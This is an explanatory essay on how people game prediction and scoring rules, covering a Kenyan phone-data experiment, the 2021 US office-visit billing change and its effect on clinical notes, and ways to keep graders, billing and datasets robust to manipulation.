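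The team then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, and set similar challenges for intelligence and overall phone activity. It randomly assigned participants to an ordinary rule or a robust one that accounted for manipulation, and showed the rule to only some of them. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners sent fewer. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

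| Typical error, all three challenges | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was only 8% higher than the ordinary rule's when secret. When people had nothing to gain from manipulation, the robust rule did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it is designed to allow for manipulation. The experiment also supports the assumption that g varies between people. The team estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to manipulate the data as someone at the 10th.

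The exact percentages are uncertain because each disclosed rule had only 216 to 252 weekly results from individual participants. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical errors were larger than the average payout of about $3.

A medical note is a harder case than the app because it contains what the doctor chose to write, whereas the app recorded what people did with their phones. If every item in the note is equally easy to fake, the robust method can only reduce all the weights together. The method would be more useful for a grader that combined the note with laboratory results, because it could shift weight to the results.

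Few hospitals could run such an experiment on their own staff, but they may not need to. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. Their predictions implied manipulation costs that were too low, but that had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. So a hospital could start by asking its clinicians and coders which items are easiest to fake.

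### The 2021 change to American visit rules

In January 2021 the United States stopped counting history and examination items when setting the billing level of an office visit. This natural experiment removed a reward for listing more items. If doctors had been writing long lists only to support their bills, their notes should have become shorter.

In *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (2022), Apathy tracked 303,547 clinicians from September 2020 to April 2021. Billing changed immediately, with the share of visits at level 3 falling by 2.6 percentage points and the share at level 5 rising by 1.9 points, an increase of about 24%. Dermatologists raised their share of level 4 visits from 22% to 34%, according to Apathy's article for Penn LDI, a health economics institute. Average note length and the time clinicians spent in the record software did not change.

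Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) examined 1.7 billion clinical notes in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*. Average length rose from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, although about 40% of clinicians shortened their notes. The time spent writing each note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes.

Data from another record system also show little time saved. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties. A year after the change, the physicians spent 7 to 16 seconds less on documentation per visit, but the time had already been falling before the new rules. The government had expected a saving of 19 seconds.

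Apathy suggests that billing changed faster because an organisation can update it centrally, while note-writing depends on thousands of individual templates and habits. Doctors may also have had little reason to clean up their templates. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023) found that physicians who shortened their notes in early 2021 mostly cut copied and templated text, while those who saved time mostly typed less. Deleting text that appears automatically mainly helps the next reader, by making the note easier to read.

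Habit probably explains only part of this, because a note is still a legal document and doctors may keep long lists in case of a lawsuit. Some were also unsure of the new rules. In a survey of family physicians that Megan Adamson presented alongside Apathy, 45% mentioned unclear guidance as a barrier.

Length may also be a poor measure of what changed. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care physicians at one medical centre, and 84% said they put less time and effort into recording symptom reviews. On a scale from 1 (mainly for billing) to 10 (mostly relevant to care), the 56 who answered both surveys rated their documentation at 5.7 in 2020 and 6.3 in 2022. These are doctors' opinions of their own notes, and the savings they perceived did not match the changes in measured time.

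None of these studies tested whether the notes became more accurate. Similar rules took effect in emergency departments in 2023, so a researcher could repeat Berdahl and colleagues' observations there to see whether unconfirmed ear examinations have become less common.

### How much of the billing change came from the rules

Visit levels were already rising before 2021. Schwartz, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *Outpatient Visits Are Growing More Complex*, trace a shift toward higher codes back to 2004, even for common problems such as headaches. Bartelt, Piff and colleagues (2023), in *More New and Existing Patient Visits Coded at Level-of-Service Four*, analyzed 368 million visits and found that the share of established-patient visits coded at level 3 fell by about 1.4 points a year before the new rules and 1.3 points a year afterwards. The rules may have caused an immediate jump without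 speeding up the longer trend. For new patients, the share at level 4 rose from 33.3% to 45.1% between December 2020 and June 2023.

Emergency departments offer a better comparison. Coleska, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, found that the share of visits billed at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points in five departments after the billing rules changed. Critical care billing, whose rules stayed the same, did not change significantly. Sicker patients are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although the study covered only one health system and the first three months after the change.

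The new rules also gave doctors a reason to add new text. A visit for a minor injury may now reach a higher level if the doctor explains why a scan was unnecessary. The explanation can be useful, but a doctor can put it in a template as easily as the findings of a normal ear examination. The departments in the study had given staff ready-made phrases to help with the new requirements.

AI scribes may further weaken the link between rewards and note length. *For the record*, a review of the technology, describes several studies in which writing time fell while notes grew longer. When extra text takes the doctor almost no time to produce, ending payment for it may not be enough to eliminate it.

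### Keeping feedback, billing and care apart

A score that only the writer sees brings little reward, so the model predicts little exaggeration. The score can still remind a doctor about a forgotten foot examination. But the employer gives up a way to pressure people who ignore advice, and the advice may have little effect, as in NYU's small trial with trainees.

*Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics* describes a more active approach at the University of Utah. In 2021 the billing department periodically audited visits and emailed feedback to clinicians. It also taught the rules, so better audit results could partly mean that clinicians had learned the department's interpretation of them.

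An employer that promises to keep scores private can later change its mind. A hospital could make this promise more believable by letting an outside body hold the scores, or by deleting each score once the doctor has seen it.

Another approach is to separate the bill from the clinical note. The doctor would write the note for the next clinician and send the insurer a short statement giving the visit level and the reason for it. If the insurer never saw the note, padding it would earn nothing. Billing by total time comes fairly close to this, because the level does not depend on any particular finding. But only 10% of the family physicians in Adamson's survey relied mainly on time.

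The separation fails if an auditor uses the note to check the statement, because the note then affects payment again. The auditor would have to use recordings, appointment times or software logs instead. American rules would also need to change. According to UTHealth Houston, Medicare requires the medical record to identify who took part in a patient's care before a clinic can bill for certain services. No trial of a separate billing statement appears to exist.

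### Secret and changing criteria

The ordinary rule in Kenya worked better when it was kept secret, and people who did not know the income rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But secrecy can also backfire. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, ambiguous rules led people to overstate more to a machine.

Companies often combine secrecy with regular refitting. Björkegren and colleagues designed one simulation to show how this can fail. In it, the ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded to the rule. The first refit reduced the error to 626 and the second to 8.4, but refitting took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule's 1.94. When the developer used only the latest round of data, the rule's weights never stopped swinging between high and low.

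Random rules are another possibility. Frankel and Kartik cite research on how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort. Björkegren and colleagues object that a random rule defeats one purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how others will judge them.

That objection is even stronger when a score affects someone's pay. A doctor who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether the software misread an honest note, so can't effectively challenge the result. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. An employer can publish the criteria and still keep most of the surprise it needs by not revealing which notes an auditor will compare with the visit.

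### Checks for people building datasets

A dataset should include the date each clinic introduced a grader, the dates of major updates, and whether the score affected pay. It should also note changes in billing rules, because researchers comparing notes from 2020 and 2022 could mistake the effect of the 2021 rules for that of new software.

Suppose a maternity unit installs a grader and the share of women with an anemia code rises from 5% to 9%. At similar units without a grader, it rises from 5% to 6%. If the units would otherwise have followed the same trend, the grader accounts for about 3 of the 4 points. This comparison can't show whether the women given the added codes had anemia.

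Developers can check whether the codes are valid by using blood tests to relabel a random sample from before and after the grader was introduced. If codes rose from 5 to 9 per 100 women, and the tests confirm 90% of the earlier codes and 60% of the later ones, then valid codes rose from 4.5 to 5.4 per 100 women and false ones from 0.5 to 3.6.

The sample must also include women without the code, or it won't reveal missed cases. Even if tests on 200 of them found no anemia, the true rate among uncoded women could be as high as about 1.5%, or 14 missed cases per 1,000 admissions, compared with 54 valid codes. Developers who care about missed cases will need a larger sample of uncoded women, which makes relabelling more expensive. They can limit the cost by using the corrected labels mainly for testing.

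Datasets should also keep the original draft, the signed note and the date of every addendum. At Kaiser, a doctor added a diagnosis in June to a note about a visit in March. If a dataset merges the addendum into the original note, a model may seem to predict the illness in March, even though nobody recorded it until June. When an AI scribe wrote the draft, comparing it with the signed note shows what the doctor changed.

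Record software can often label text as typed, copied or taken from a template. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* analysed 60,127 notes and found that trainee doctors had copied 50% of their text, taken 34% from templates and typed 16%. With those labels, a developer can count an examination once even if a doctor copied it into ten notes. The labels don't show whether the text is true, since a doctor can type a made-up finding or copy a diagnosis that is still correct.

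Keeping more versions of a record also exposes more private information. A hospital could delete the recordings it used for relabelling and keep only the corrected labels, but then nobody could check the reviewers' decisions.
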